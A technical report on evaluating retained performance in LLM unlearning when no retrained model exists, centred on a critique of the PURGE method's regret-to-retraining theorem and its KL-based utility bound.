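# Checking guarantees on retained performance in LLM unlearning when no retrained model exists

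## What is an unlearned model compared with, and why is that model missing?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of some training data from a model that has already learned from it. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Most early work responded to privacy law, above all the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Developers cannot delete a person's data from a neural network as they would delete a row from a database, because training spreads the effect of each document over the same weights that hold everything else. Developers now also want to correct models that have picked up toxic, outdated or dangerous material, according to *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024). These models are mostly large language models (LLMs), which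 learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

In this report's running example, a developer trains a language model, the original model, on 1,000 documents. A novelist then asks the developer to remove ten of them, which are her essays. These ten are the forget set, and the other 990 are the retain set. The developer could train a new model from scratch on the retain set, which would give the retrained model. The developer could instead adjust the original model, in a fraction of the time, until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the essays. The result is an unlearned model. Retained performance, which many papers call utility, is how well a model does on whatever it was not supposed to lose, including the retain set, questions on other subjects, and general fluency.

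Retraining is the usual standard because the ten essays can't have influenced the retrained model. That model may still answer some questions about them correctly, because the retain set can contain the same facts. If one essay mentions that the town library opened in 1932, and three newspaper articles in the retain set mention it too, the retrained model will probably give the right date, and the unlearned model should as well. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the target of unlearning as the additional knowledge that the model has only because it trained on the forget set, so wrong answers about the essays don't prove that unlearning succeeded.

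### Exact and approximate unlearning

A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents in training, so two runs with different seeds on the same 990 documents produce slightly different models. "The retrained model" is therefore shorthand for a distribution of models, and the formal definitions compare distributions.

D is the full training data, F is the forget set and D∖F is the retain set. The training procedure A produces the original model A(D) from the full data and the retrained model A(D∖F) from the retain set. The unlearning procedure U takes the original model, F and D, and produces the unlearned model U(A(D), F, D). Unlearning is exact if U(A(D), F, D) and A(D∖F) have the same distribution. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) uses this definition and introduces PURGE, a method that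 rewards a model for answers that contain no terms from a forbidden list.

Exact unlearning is possible if the developer plans for it. In the SISA scheme, she splits the 1,000 documents into, say, ten groups of 100, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. If all ten essays are in one group, she retrains that model on the remaining 90 documents and leaves the other nine models unchanged. Liu observes that using this algorithm is itself proof of unlearning. But she has to choose the scheme before training begins, and large models owe much of their ability to learning from all the data at once. Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge in *Unlearning in LLMs* that such schemes are rarely practical for modern LLMs.

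The approximate version borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much any one record can influence a published result. An unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set F and every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

The definition requires that, for any set of models, the chance that retraining produces a model in the set is close to the chance that unlearning does, up to a factor e^ε and a small allowance δ. Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and 20% of retraining runs produce a model that gets the library date right. Then between about 17% and 23% of unlearning runs must produce such a model. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

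Since the inequalities must hold for every R, no finite set of tests can establish them. A proof can, and work that provides one is called certified unlearning, though Liu notes that many of the results cover only convex problems, a class of simpler optimisation problems that does not include LLM training. Testing can still reveal violations, but it takes a lot of computation. For a NeurIPS 2023 competition, the organisers kept 512 secret retrained models to compare with 512 unlearned ones from each entrant, which was feasible because every model was a small image classifier.

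### Measuring the distance between two models

Comparing weights says little about behaviour, so researchers more often compare predictions, and the common measure is the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. Take a question with two possible answers. The retrained model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, while the unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence from the first to the second is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. The order matters: with P and Q swapped, the same pair gives about 0.37. For a language model the outcomes are all the tokens that could come next, and one averages over many positions in many texts.

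KL divergence depends on which model the unlearned model is compared with. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measure the KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models in a toy classification task, where retraining takes little compute. With language models, they measure it between the unlearned model and the model they started from.

### Why forgetting damages other abilities

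Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction loss, its average penalty for giving low probability to the text that comes next. Gradient ascent instead changes the weights to raise that loss on the documents in the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a fix for gradient ascent, also lowers the probability of the forget-set text, but its updates on each passage shrink as the passage's probability falls below what the original model gave it.

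Gradient ascent needed this repair because its loss has no upper limit. It keeps making large changes to the weights even after the model can no longer predict a passage, and since the same weights also serve the other 990 documents, performance on those suffers too. On TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 invented authors, Zhang and colleagues found that utility quickly fell to zero and the model's answers turned to gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly, then got worse too. NPO multiplies the gradient for each passage by a weight of 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the passage's current probability divided by its original one and β is a setting. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its original value. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.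 The model can still collapse, so developers commonly add further training on retained documents, or a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model on them. That penalty keeps the unlearned model near the original model but contains no information about the retrained one.

### Why the retrained model is missing

The most familiar reason the retrained model is missing is its cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, and Epoch AI considers it significantly uncertain. The order of magnitude still looks current. *The price of the frontier*, a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer who retrained to check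 one unlearning request would pay roughly that sum again, and would need several runs to see a distribution.

Retraining would not have to repeat the whole research programme. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, about 10% of its R&D compute spending. The rest went on experiments and other work that a second run with a known recipe can skip.

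Smaller models cost far less to train. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for about $35,000 each. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) calls retraining billion-parameter models computationally infeasible. That claim fits the largest commercial models but is too broad, because a well-funded academic group could retrain a model with seven billion parameters if it had the data.

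An outside auditor usually does not have the data needed to retrain the model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training set size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers published both data and code. For most other models, only the developer can remove particular documents and retrain, and an outside auditor could not do so even with unlimited money.

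Zaradoukas and colleagues worked as outsiders of this kind when they tested PURGE on RWKU, a benchmark that gives the target as an entity or concept but supplies no forget set or retain set. To make a substitute, they asked the model the benchmark's questions, used GPT-4 to extract the names and terms that describe the target from the answers, checked the results by hand and kept the top 50. These terms are enough to train against, but they can't be used to produce a retrained model, because that requires removing the target's data from a training corpus that outsiders have never seen. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), a follow-up on the design of PURGE's reward, also starts from the premise that the training data of deployed models is out of reach.

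When a request names a topic, even a developer who holds all the data may not know which documents to leave out of retraining. Suppose the novelist asks the developer to remove everything about her, and 30 further documents review her books or quote her in passing. The retrained model could be the one trained on the 990 documents that remain without her ten essays, or the one trained on the 960 that remain without those 30 as well. Liu gives the real cases of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens, and of a newspaper that can list its articles but not all the quotations and paraphrases of them. Triantafillou and colleagues would call removing the ten listed essays "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the different problem of removing everything in the data that carries the concept. They add that some very general abilities may have no natural set of documents to leave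 out, in which case no retrained model is defined. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", reserves it for cases with a precisely specified forget set. Whether retraining is the right standard at all remains in dispute.

### Two comparisons that are easily confused

When the retrained model is unavailable, most evaluations compare the unlearned model with the original, which is always available. They therefore test whether retained performance stayed near the original model's rather than the retrained model's. Here are four invented sets of scores, each out of 100, on questions unrelated to the novelist.

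| Case | Original | Retrained | Unlearned | Gap to original | Gap to retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 79 | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 79 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 71 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 80 | 86 | 80 | 0 | 6 |

In case A the distinction is harmless. In B and C the ten essays taught the model something useful well beyond the subject of the novelist. Perhaps they were the only long arguments in the collection, and the model reasoned better for having read them. Retraining without them lowers the score by ten points. The unlearned model in B has kept that benefit, and it passes the usual utility check although its score is far from the retrained model's. The one in C fails the check even though it scores almost the same as the retrained model. In D the essays were full of errors and had been lowering the model's performance.

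The gap to the retrained model can be no larger than the gap to the original plus the gap between the original and the retrained model. In case B, 9 is less than 1 + 10. A small gap to the original therefore shows that the gap to the retrained model is small only if we also know that retraining would have changed little. That may well be true when the forget set is 1% of the data, but it can't be checked without a retrained model. KL divergence does not obey this inequality in general, so the inference is even harder to justify when the gaps are measured that way. If the original model were tested as though it had been unlearned, its gap to itself would be zero and it would pass perfectly, even though it still retains all ten essays.

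Both comparisons appear in the PURGE paper. Zaradoukas and colleagues' retention condition is that the unlearned model's loss on retained data should be about the same as the original model's. They define exact unlearning by comparison with the retrained model. Because they cannot access the training corpus, they verify unlearning only with empirical tests, which use the original model as the baseline. Their main result is that PURGE preserves 98% of the original utility. The paper also lists a theoretical guarantee that uses KL divergence to bound utility retention with high probability. To interpret any such bound, one has to know which of the two models it refers to.

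## What does the regret-to-retraining theorem claim, and does its proof support it?

PURGE's main guarantee on utility compares the unlearned model with the original. In the paper's appendix, Zaradoukas and colleagues also claim that PURGE's average loss approaches the retrained model's as training goes on, but their proof does not establish this. Extra assumptions would close most of the gaps in the proof, but a more fundamental one is that the reward PURGE trains on contains no information about retained tasks.

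### How PURGE trains a model

PURGE uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, written π, because it gives a probability to every possible answer to a question. PURGE builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems.

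Before training, the developer needs probe questions and the list of 50 forbidden terms. The probes come from a set that RWKU supplies for teaching models to refuse. In the running example, the list might include the novelist's name, the titles of her essays and the town library she wrote about.

The current model writes a group of answers to each probe in a batch. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains nothing on the list and 0 otherwise. A multi-word entry counts as present only if all its words appear. The reward depends on nothing else, so false or empty answers can also earn 1. A paraphrase of an essay that avoids the listed words earns 1 too, a weakness that Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge.

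PURGE then compares each answer with the others in its group. The answer's advantage is

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 10⁻⁸).

Suppose six of eight answers are clean and two mention the library. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each clean answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two has −1.73. If all eight are clean, every advantage is zero and the reward changes nothing for that question.

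Next, the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of all the answers:

min(Π·A, clip(Π, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Π is a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The clip function limits Π to between 1−ε and 1+ε (this ε is unrelated to the one in certified unlearning). With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% in a clean answer or fallen by 20% in a penalised one.

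The last term is a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref. PURGE estimates it token by token as r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero if the two probabilities are equal and 0.19 if the current model's is twice the reference model's. The tokens all come from answers to probes, so the penalty measures drift on the probes and not on retained tasks.

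An outer loop repeats the procedure T times. At the start of each round, the algorithm saves a copy of the current model as the new reference. The training curves in the paper run to about 1,000 steps.

### What the theorem states

Let π_t be the model at update t, and let π_r be the retrained model. Theorem 3, which Zaradoukas and colleagues call "Regret-to-Retraining", is

(1/T) · Σ (E[ℓ under π_t] − E[ℓ under π_r]) = O(1/√T),

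where the sum runs over t = 1 to T. Each E is an average over questions and over answers drawn from the model in question, and ℓ is the per-token loss that "GRPO implicitly optimizes". The left side is the regret. The right side means that the regret is at most C/√T for some constant C, which the theorem leaves open. A hundred times as many updates would cut the bound to a tenth.

Assumption 1 holds the hyperparameters constant during training, including the step size η and the penalty weight β, but the theorem requires a step size that shrinks as η0/√t. The theorem also requires that the KL penalty keep every π_t near the original model.

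The bound limits only how far a model's loss can exceed the retrained model's. A model with a lower loss than the retrained one has negative regret and easily satisfies the bound. Two models can also have the same average loss while giving quite different answers.

Zaradoukas and colleagues read more into the theorem. They say that a fairly short run of PURGE does about as well on the kept tasks as full retraining would, and costs far less. They maintain that the theorem holds but say they cannot measure it because they cannot train an LLM from scratch, so they left it out of the main text. They invite other researchers to demonstrate the theorem empirically and to question whether retraining is the gold standard. Anyone attempting a demonstration should look at the proof first, because it determines what there is to demonstrate.

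### The bound that the proof borrows

The proof treats GRPO as a case of mirror descent, an older method for minimising a convex function. (A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph.) At each step, mirror descent replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the current point and minimises that plus a penalty for moving away. When the points are probability distributions and the penalty is the KL divergence, the step is

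π_{t+1} = the π that minimises ⟨g_t, π⟩ + (1/η_t)·KL(π‖π_t),

where g_t is the gradient of the loss at π_t and ⟨g_t, π⟩ multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up. The solution has a simple form: multiply each outcome's probability by e^(−η_t × its gradient), then rescale so that the probabilities add to 1. If two answers have probability 0.5 each, the gradient is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and the step size is 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62.

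Beck and Teboulle (2003), in *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization*, gave the analysis that the PURGE proof cites. It needs two inequalities. Convexity gives

f(π_t) − f(π_r) ≤ ⟨g_t, π_t − π_r⟩,

and the fact that each step is an exact minimum gives

η_t·⟨g_t, π_t − π_r⟩ ≤ KL(π_r‖π_t) − KL(π_r‖π_{t+1}) + η_t²·G²/2,

where G is the largest entry of any gradient in absolute value. With a constant step size η, adding up the second inequality makes the KL terms cancel in pairs. Only the first and the last survive, and the last has a minus sign, so one can drop it. The total regret is then at most KL(π_r‖π_1)/η + ηTG²/2. What matters is the distance from the comparison model to the starting point, which in unlearning is the original model.

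### Where the proof departs from it

The PURGE paper attributes its key inequality to a "Theorem 2.1" of Beck and Teboulle, but their theorems are numbered 4.1, 4.2 and 5.1. The inequality also differs from theirs because it uses the distance to the last model instead of the first, bounding the total by KL(π_r‖π_T)/η_T plus the gradient terms.

That version is false in general. One counterexample has two possible answers, A and B, with a reward of 1 for A. The original model gives A a probability of about two in a billion (odds of e^−20), and exact mirror descent with steps of 1/√t raises it to 0.99 by update 175. If the comparison model is the model after update 175, the KL term is zero and the right side is about 12.5, but the left side is about 115 because the model almost never chose A for most of the run.

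A correct version exists, but it needs a bound on the KL divergence from the retrained model to every model in the run, which the proof doesn't establish. When the steps shrink, the KL terms no longer cancel, because each has a different factor 1/η_t. The remainder is at most K/η_T, where K is the largest value of KL(π_r‖π_t) during the run.

KL divergence has no upper limit on probability distributions, which can keep the average regret of mirror descent from shrinking to zero. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Scale-Free Online Learning*, construct losses of size 1 for which mirror descent with KL divergence and steps of 1/√t has a total regret of at least T/6 for any T from 120 up, so the average regret is at least one sixth. Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging*, explain that the algorithm moves far from some comparison model while its steps are large,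 and by the time that model has lower losses, the steps are too small to get back. They fix this by mixing a little of the starting point into every step.

These are worst cases, in which an opponent chooses the losses as training proceeds. For a single fixed loss that the retrained model minimises, K can exceed KL(π_r‖π_1) by at most G²η0²(1 + ln T)/2, which follows from summing Beck and Teboulle's inequality. This worsens the rate by only a factor of ln T, so if this were the only gap, a slightly weaker form of the theorem would still hold.

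The paper is also inconsistent about the step size η. Assumption 1 makes it constant and the theorem makes it shrink, while Algorithm 1 uses the same letter for the number of weight updates per batch. With a constant step size, the bound on the average regret levels off at ηG²/2 (0.05 for η = 0.1 and G = 1) instead of going to zero. The paper lists learning rates for the five comparison methods but not for PURGE, so readers can't tell from the list which schedule the experiments followed.

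For the second inequality above, the proof also assumes that each GRPO update exactly solves the mirror-descent minimization. PURGE instead takes a few gradient steps on a clipped objective, using a handful of sampled answers. These steps adjust the weights of a neural network, so changing the probabilities for one question disturbs those for others. The set of distributions that a network can produce is also generally not convex, because averaging the output distributions of two networks usually gives one that no single setting of the weights can reproduce. GRPO also divides each question's reward by a standard deviation that changes during training, so successive gradients belong to differently weighted losses. A guarantee for mirror descent therefore doesn't carry over to GRPO unless someone bounds the error in each update, though GRPO may still train well.

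The proof needs the KL penalty to measure distance from the current model for the mirror-descent step, and distance from the original model to keep the trained model near it. PURGE's penalty can't do both. Algorithm 1 resets the reference to the current model in every round, which fits the mirror-descent step (with a constant step of 1/β, so the floor returns) but lets the model drift away from the original. Suppose each round raises the odds of some answer by 22%, which moves the model at most about 0.005 nats from the previous round's model. After 50 rounds, an answer that began at 1% has reached 99.6%, and the model is about 4.6 nats from the original on that question. If the outer loop runs only once, the reference remains the original model, but then the penalty is no longer the one in the mirror-descent step.

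Finally, the theorem is about the average over all the models produced during training, but the developer releases only the last one. An average gap of 0.01 over 11,000 updates could still leave a gap of 1.1 in each of the last 100 models. Beck and Teboulle's own guarantee is for the best point of the run, which suggests that the developer could save checkpoints and keep the one with the lowest loss on the retain set. She doesn't need a retrained model for this, because its loss is the same in every comparison and so doesn't affect which checkpoint is best.

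### A reward that ignores retained tasks

The last line of the proof uses the convexity inequality again to turn a bound on ⟨G_t, π_r − π_t⟩, where G_t is the gradient that drives the update, into a bound on the difference in loss. This step is valid only if G_t is the gradient of the loss in the conclusion, with its sign reversed because PURGE maximises. Orabona (2019), in the textbook *Online Learning*, calls the inequality the only reason that the simplest method of the family works.

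In the proof, G_t is the gradient of "suppression reward plus task loss", but the objective that PURGE maximises has no task loss. It consists of the KL penalty and the clipped advantages, which come entirely from the forbidden list.

The conclusion that Zaradoukas and colleagues draw about the kept tasks requires ℓ to be a loss on retained material, and PURGE never computes the gradient of such a loss. The theorem's wording could also be taken literally, with ℓ as whatever GRPO optimises. Then ℓ is 1 minus the reward, and its average is how often the model mentions a forbidden term. The theorem would imply that PURGE's models mention the terms, on average, hardly more often than the retrained model does. That may well be true, but it is a result about forgetting rather than about the kept tasks.

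The consequence is visible in a toy case where the policy is a table with a separate row of probabilities for each question, so every update can be exact and the objections about networks don't apply. One row is a probe about the novelist. Another is a retained yes-or-no question on which the 990 remaining documents divide evenly, so the retrained model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The ten essays leaned towards "yes", and the original model gives "yes" 0.654 and "no" 0.346. On evenly divided text, the retrained model's prediction loss is 0.693 nats and the original's is 0.743, a gap of 0.05.

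Training on the probe lowers the probability of forbidden terms in the first row but leaves the second row unchanged. The gap on the retained question and its average over the run therefore stay at 0.05 nats, regardless of the number of updates. For any constant C, the theorem's bound of C/√T falls below 0.05 once T exceeds 400·C², so the theorem is false for all such T.

Adding the retained question to the batch would not help. Neither "yes" nor "no" is on the forbidden list, so every answer earns a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero. The reward therefore contributes no gradient, and neither does the KL penalty while the model still matches its reference.

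In a real network the rows share weights, so training on the probes would change the answer to the retained question somewhat. The reward does not distinguish a shift towards 0.5 from a shift towards 0.8, so any movement towards the retrained model would come from chance or from some regularity of neural networks that does not appear in the proof.

Even if the algorithm included a task loss, as the proof assumes, zero regret would not guarantee that the unlearned model matches the retrained model on retained text. Suppose training minimises the share of answers that mention a forbidden term plus the prediction loss on retained text. The retrained model legitimately mentions the library in 10% of its answers, because newspaper articles in the retain set cover it. Its prediction loss is 2.00, so its total is 2.10. An unlearned model that never mentions the library and has a prediction loss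 of 2.10 has the same total, so its regret is zero, but it is 0.10 nats worse on retained text. In general, the retained gap can be as large as the combined regret plus the retrained model's rate of forbidden mentions, and more training doesn't reduce that rate.

### When the theorem would hold

The following conditions together would make the statement true.

1. The algorithm minimises the prediction loss on the retain set. If it minimises a sum with a suppression term, the retrained model must almost never mention a forbidden term.
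2. The loss is convex in the policy, the available policies form a convex set, and each update is the exact mirror-descent step or misses it by errors whose average shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.
3. The model never gives retained text a probability below some fixed positive level. The slope of −ln p is −1/p, so a token with a probability of 0.001 already contributes a gradient of size 1,000.
4. The steps shrink as 1/√t and KL(π_r‖π_t) stays below some K throughout, or the developer fixes T in advance and uses a constant step proportional to 1/√T. In the second case only the distance from the retrained model to the original matters.
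5. The conclusion applies to the average over the run or to the best checkpoint, and not automatically to the final model.

Meeting the first condition would turn PURGE into a different method, because it requires the retain set, and Zaradoukas and colleagues designed PURGE for cases where nobody outside the developer has that set. A table of probabilities can meet the second condition, but a language model does not without modification.

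Even then, the theorem would have less to do with retraining than its name suggests. The mirror-descent bound holds for any comparison policy in the set, and the proof never uses the fact that π_r was trained without the forget set. Further training on the retain set alone would satisfy the bound without any forgetting. If the original model already predicts the 990 documents as well as the retrained model does, its regret is zero from the start, even though it hasn't forgotten any of the ten essays.

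### How large the constant is

Suppose the conditions do hold, with η0 = 1 and no gradient entry larger than 1. The total regret is then at most K·√T plus half the sum of 1/√t, and that second part is no more than √T. Dividing by T gives

average regret ≤ (K + 1)/√T,

which agrees with a more general bound that Orabona and Pál prove. To guarantee a gap of g, the developer needs ((K + 1)/g)² updates. With a constant step tuned to a known T, Beck and Teboulle's estimate gives 2K/g² instead, where K needs to cover only the distance from the retrained model to the original.

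| K (nats) | Bound after 1,000 updates, shrinking steps | Updates for a gap of 0.01, shrinking steps | Updates for a gap of 0.01, tuned constant step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.033 | about 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 1.6 | about 26 million | 1 million |

The first row looks feasible, but the last does not, because 26 million updates is about 26,000 times the length of the paper's runs. Which row applies depends partly on whether divergence is measured per token or per answer, which the proof never specifies. The proof uses distributions over tokens, but the reward scores whole answers. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a gap of 0.05 nats per token becomes 50 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens.

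K can't be measured without the retrained model, because it is the divergence from that model to the models along the run. Zaradoukas and colleagues report a KL divergence of about 0.05 for most of their targets, but theirs is the divergence from the unlearned model to the original, so it can't be used as K. The constant step in the last column also requires the retrained model, since tuning it depends on the distance from that model to the original. Beck and Teboulle avoid this problem by starting from a uniform distribution over n outcomes. The divergence from any distribution to the uniform one is at most ln n (10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens). Unlearning starts from a trained model, which gives many tokens a probability close to zero, so no such limit applies.

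On the probe questions, successful unlearning also makes K grow. In the suppression result that accompanies Theorem 3, the probability of a forbidden term falls by a constant factor with each update. If that factor is 0.99 and the retrained model still mentions the library in 10% of its answers, the divergence from the retrained model to the unlearned one rises by about 0.001 nats per update and passes 11 nats after 11,000 updates. When K grows in proportion to T, (K + 1)/√T increases with further training.

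## Which guarantees can be checked without the retrained model?

Tests can check a guarantee on retained performance if it compares the unlearned model with the original model. When no retrained model exists, a guarantee relative to one can be supported only by a proof based on assumptions about training. The table sorts the main guarantees for LLM unlearning by the model used for comparison.

| Guarantee | Compares the unlearned model with | Observable | Unknown |
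|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE's regret bound | The retrained model | The loss of each model during training | The retrained model's loss, and the constant |
| PURGE's KL bound on utility | The original model | The divergence and the scores | Nothing, if the developer uses retained questions |
| Held-out sample bound | The original model | Both models' scores on the sample | Whether the sample represents the retain set |
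| Certified unlearning | The retrained model | The training procedure and its settings | Whether the assumptions about the loss hold |
| Unlearning after private training | The model that the same private training gives without the forget set | The noise and other settings | How far that model is from an ordinary retrained one |
| Projection away from retain gradients | The model one update earlier | The retain loss before and after each update | How sharply the loss curves |

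### The regret bound and its missing constant

Theorem 3 limits the average regret after T updates to C/√T. The developer can record her own models' average loss, but she cannot observe the retrained model's loss or C, which depends on the distance to that model.

Even with a retrained model, no finite run could contradict the theorem, because the theorem gives no value for C. Suppose the average regret is still 0.05 after 1,000 updates. With C = 1.6, the bound C/√T is 0.051, so the run satisfies it. If the regret is still 0.05 after 100,000 updates, C = 16 gives the same bound. Any finished run satisfies the bound throughout if C is set to the largest value that the regret times √T reaches during the run. The toy case with the yes-or-no question refutes the theorem only because the gap there provably stays at 0.05 for every T.

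A long run could still provide evidence if the developer knew the retrained model's loss, which she needs to calculate the regret. If the regret shrinks as 1/√T, four times as many updates should halve it, so a regret that stayed flat over several quadruplings would be strong evidence against the theorem. Without the retrained model's loss, she sees only that the average loss falls and levels off at, say, 2.1 nats. The theorem then implies that the retrained model's loss is at least 2.1 nats, but she can't check this.

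### PURGE's bound on the change from the original model

The guarantee on utility in the main text of the PURGE paper, Theorem 2, concerns the original model. Let u be any score between 0 and 1 for an answer to a question, and let Δ be the change in its average over retained questions when the unlearned model π′ replaces the original model π*. Then

Δ ≤ √(½ · KL(π′‖π*)).

The proof takes three steps. For a single question, let P and Q be the probabilities that the unlearned and original models give to each possible answer y. The total variation distance between them is

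TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

which equals the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any set of answers. The average score can't change by more than this. The worst case is a score of 1 for every answer that P favours and 0 for every answer that Q favours, and there the change is exactly TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, then gives TV ≤ √(KL/2). Finally, one averages over questions. The average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the bound holds for the average divergence.

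For example, suppose the original model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The total variation distance is 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.37, so the bound is 0.43. A score that rewards only "no" falls by 0.4, just within the bound.

This theorem is correct and holds with certainty, although the paper's list of contributions says "high probability". Only an error in measuring the divergence or the scores could make an experiment appear to violate it. A check can therefore only establish whether the bound is small enough to be useful.

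### The reported check

Zaradoukas and colleagues ran PURGE on Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, removing one famous person at a time. They report a KL divergence of about 0.05, which gives a bound of √0.025, or 0.158. They read this as a relative drop in utility of at most 16% and find every observed drop within the limit. RWKU has four utility scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

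| Score | Original | PURGE | Change | Lowest rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions) | 0.680 | 0.644 | −0.036 | 0.672 |
| Reasoning (BBH, with written-out steps) | 0.428 | 0.418 | −0.010 | 0.389 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA, common misconceptions) | 0.348 | 0.327 | −0.021 | 0.339 |
| Factuality (TriviaQA, short factual answers) | 0.383 | 0.423 | +0.040 | 0.256 |

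PURGE's four scores add up to 98.5% of the original model's, close to the paper's headline figure of 98%. Factuality rose, which offsets part of the loss, and the other three scores add up to 95% of the original's. PURGE scores lower than all five rivals on general ability and truthfulness, though the differences are about the size of the standard deviations in the paper. Of the two scores on questions about neighbours, RWKU's term for people and facts close to the target, one rose from 0.498 to 0.513 and the other fell from 0.538 to 0.525. A fifth utility score, fluency, rose from 133.58 to 140.90. It measures how varied the word sequences are, so a stream of random words would also score well. The theorem doesn't apply to fluency because the score doesn't lie between 0 and 1.

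The bound limits absolute rather than relative change, so a fall of 0.158 from the original factuality score of 0.383 would pass the check, even though it is a relative loss of 41%.

Every rival method would also stay within the 0.158 limit. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer counterfactual answers about the target, has the largest drop in the table. Its factuality score fell by 0.127, a third of the original. The rivals have their own KL divergences, so 0.158 is not strictly their bound, but a limit they all meet can't show that PURGE preserves utility unusually well.

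The check can also be judged against the size of the forgetting effect. PURGE lowered recall of the target from 0.483 to 0.428 on fill-in-the-blank items, from 0.523 to 0.422 on questions and from 0.601 to 0.481 on adversarial prompts. The largest drop was 0.120. The check would still have passed if PURGE had reduced performance on retained tasks by as much as it reduced recall of the target.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) report a harsher case in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability in GRPO-based LLM Unlearning*. They trained Qwen2.5 models to forget ten RWKU targets using four rewards, including one based on PURGE's forbidden terms and another that rewards refusing. After a short supervised warm-up, the three-billion-parameter model trained with the refusal reward refused or avoided all the held-out questions about the typical target. Its median drop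 on the neighbour score was 0.129, which is also below 0.158.

### Is the divergence per token or per answer?

The theorem requires the divergence between distributions over whole answers, because the score u applies to whole answers. PURGE's training objective, however, averages token-by-token estimates of the divergence over the answer. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for GRPO, does the same in *grpo_trainer.py*, where the logged value "kl" is the sum of the token estimates divided by the number of tokens. If the 0.05 in the PURGE paper follows this convention, as seems likely, it is an average per token.

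The bound then depends on the length of the answer:

| Answer length (tokens) | KL per answer at 0.05 per token | Bound on the change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.58 |

A score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, so from 40 tokens onwards the bound excludes nothing. Pinsker's inequality is known to be loose for large divergences, but replacing it with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), barely helps. That bound always stays below 1, but at 5 nats it still allows a change of 0.997. The figure of 0.158 could still hold for multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token, but not for the reasoning tasks, where the model writes out its steps.

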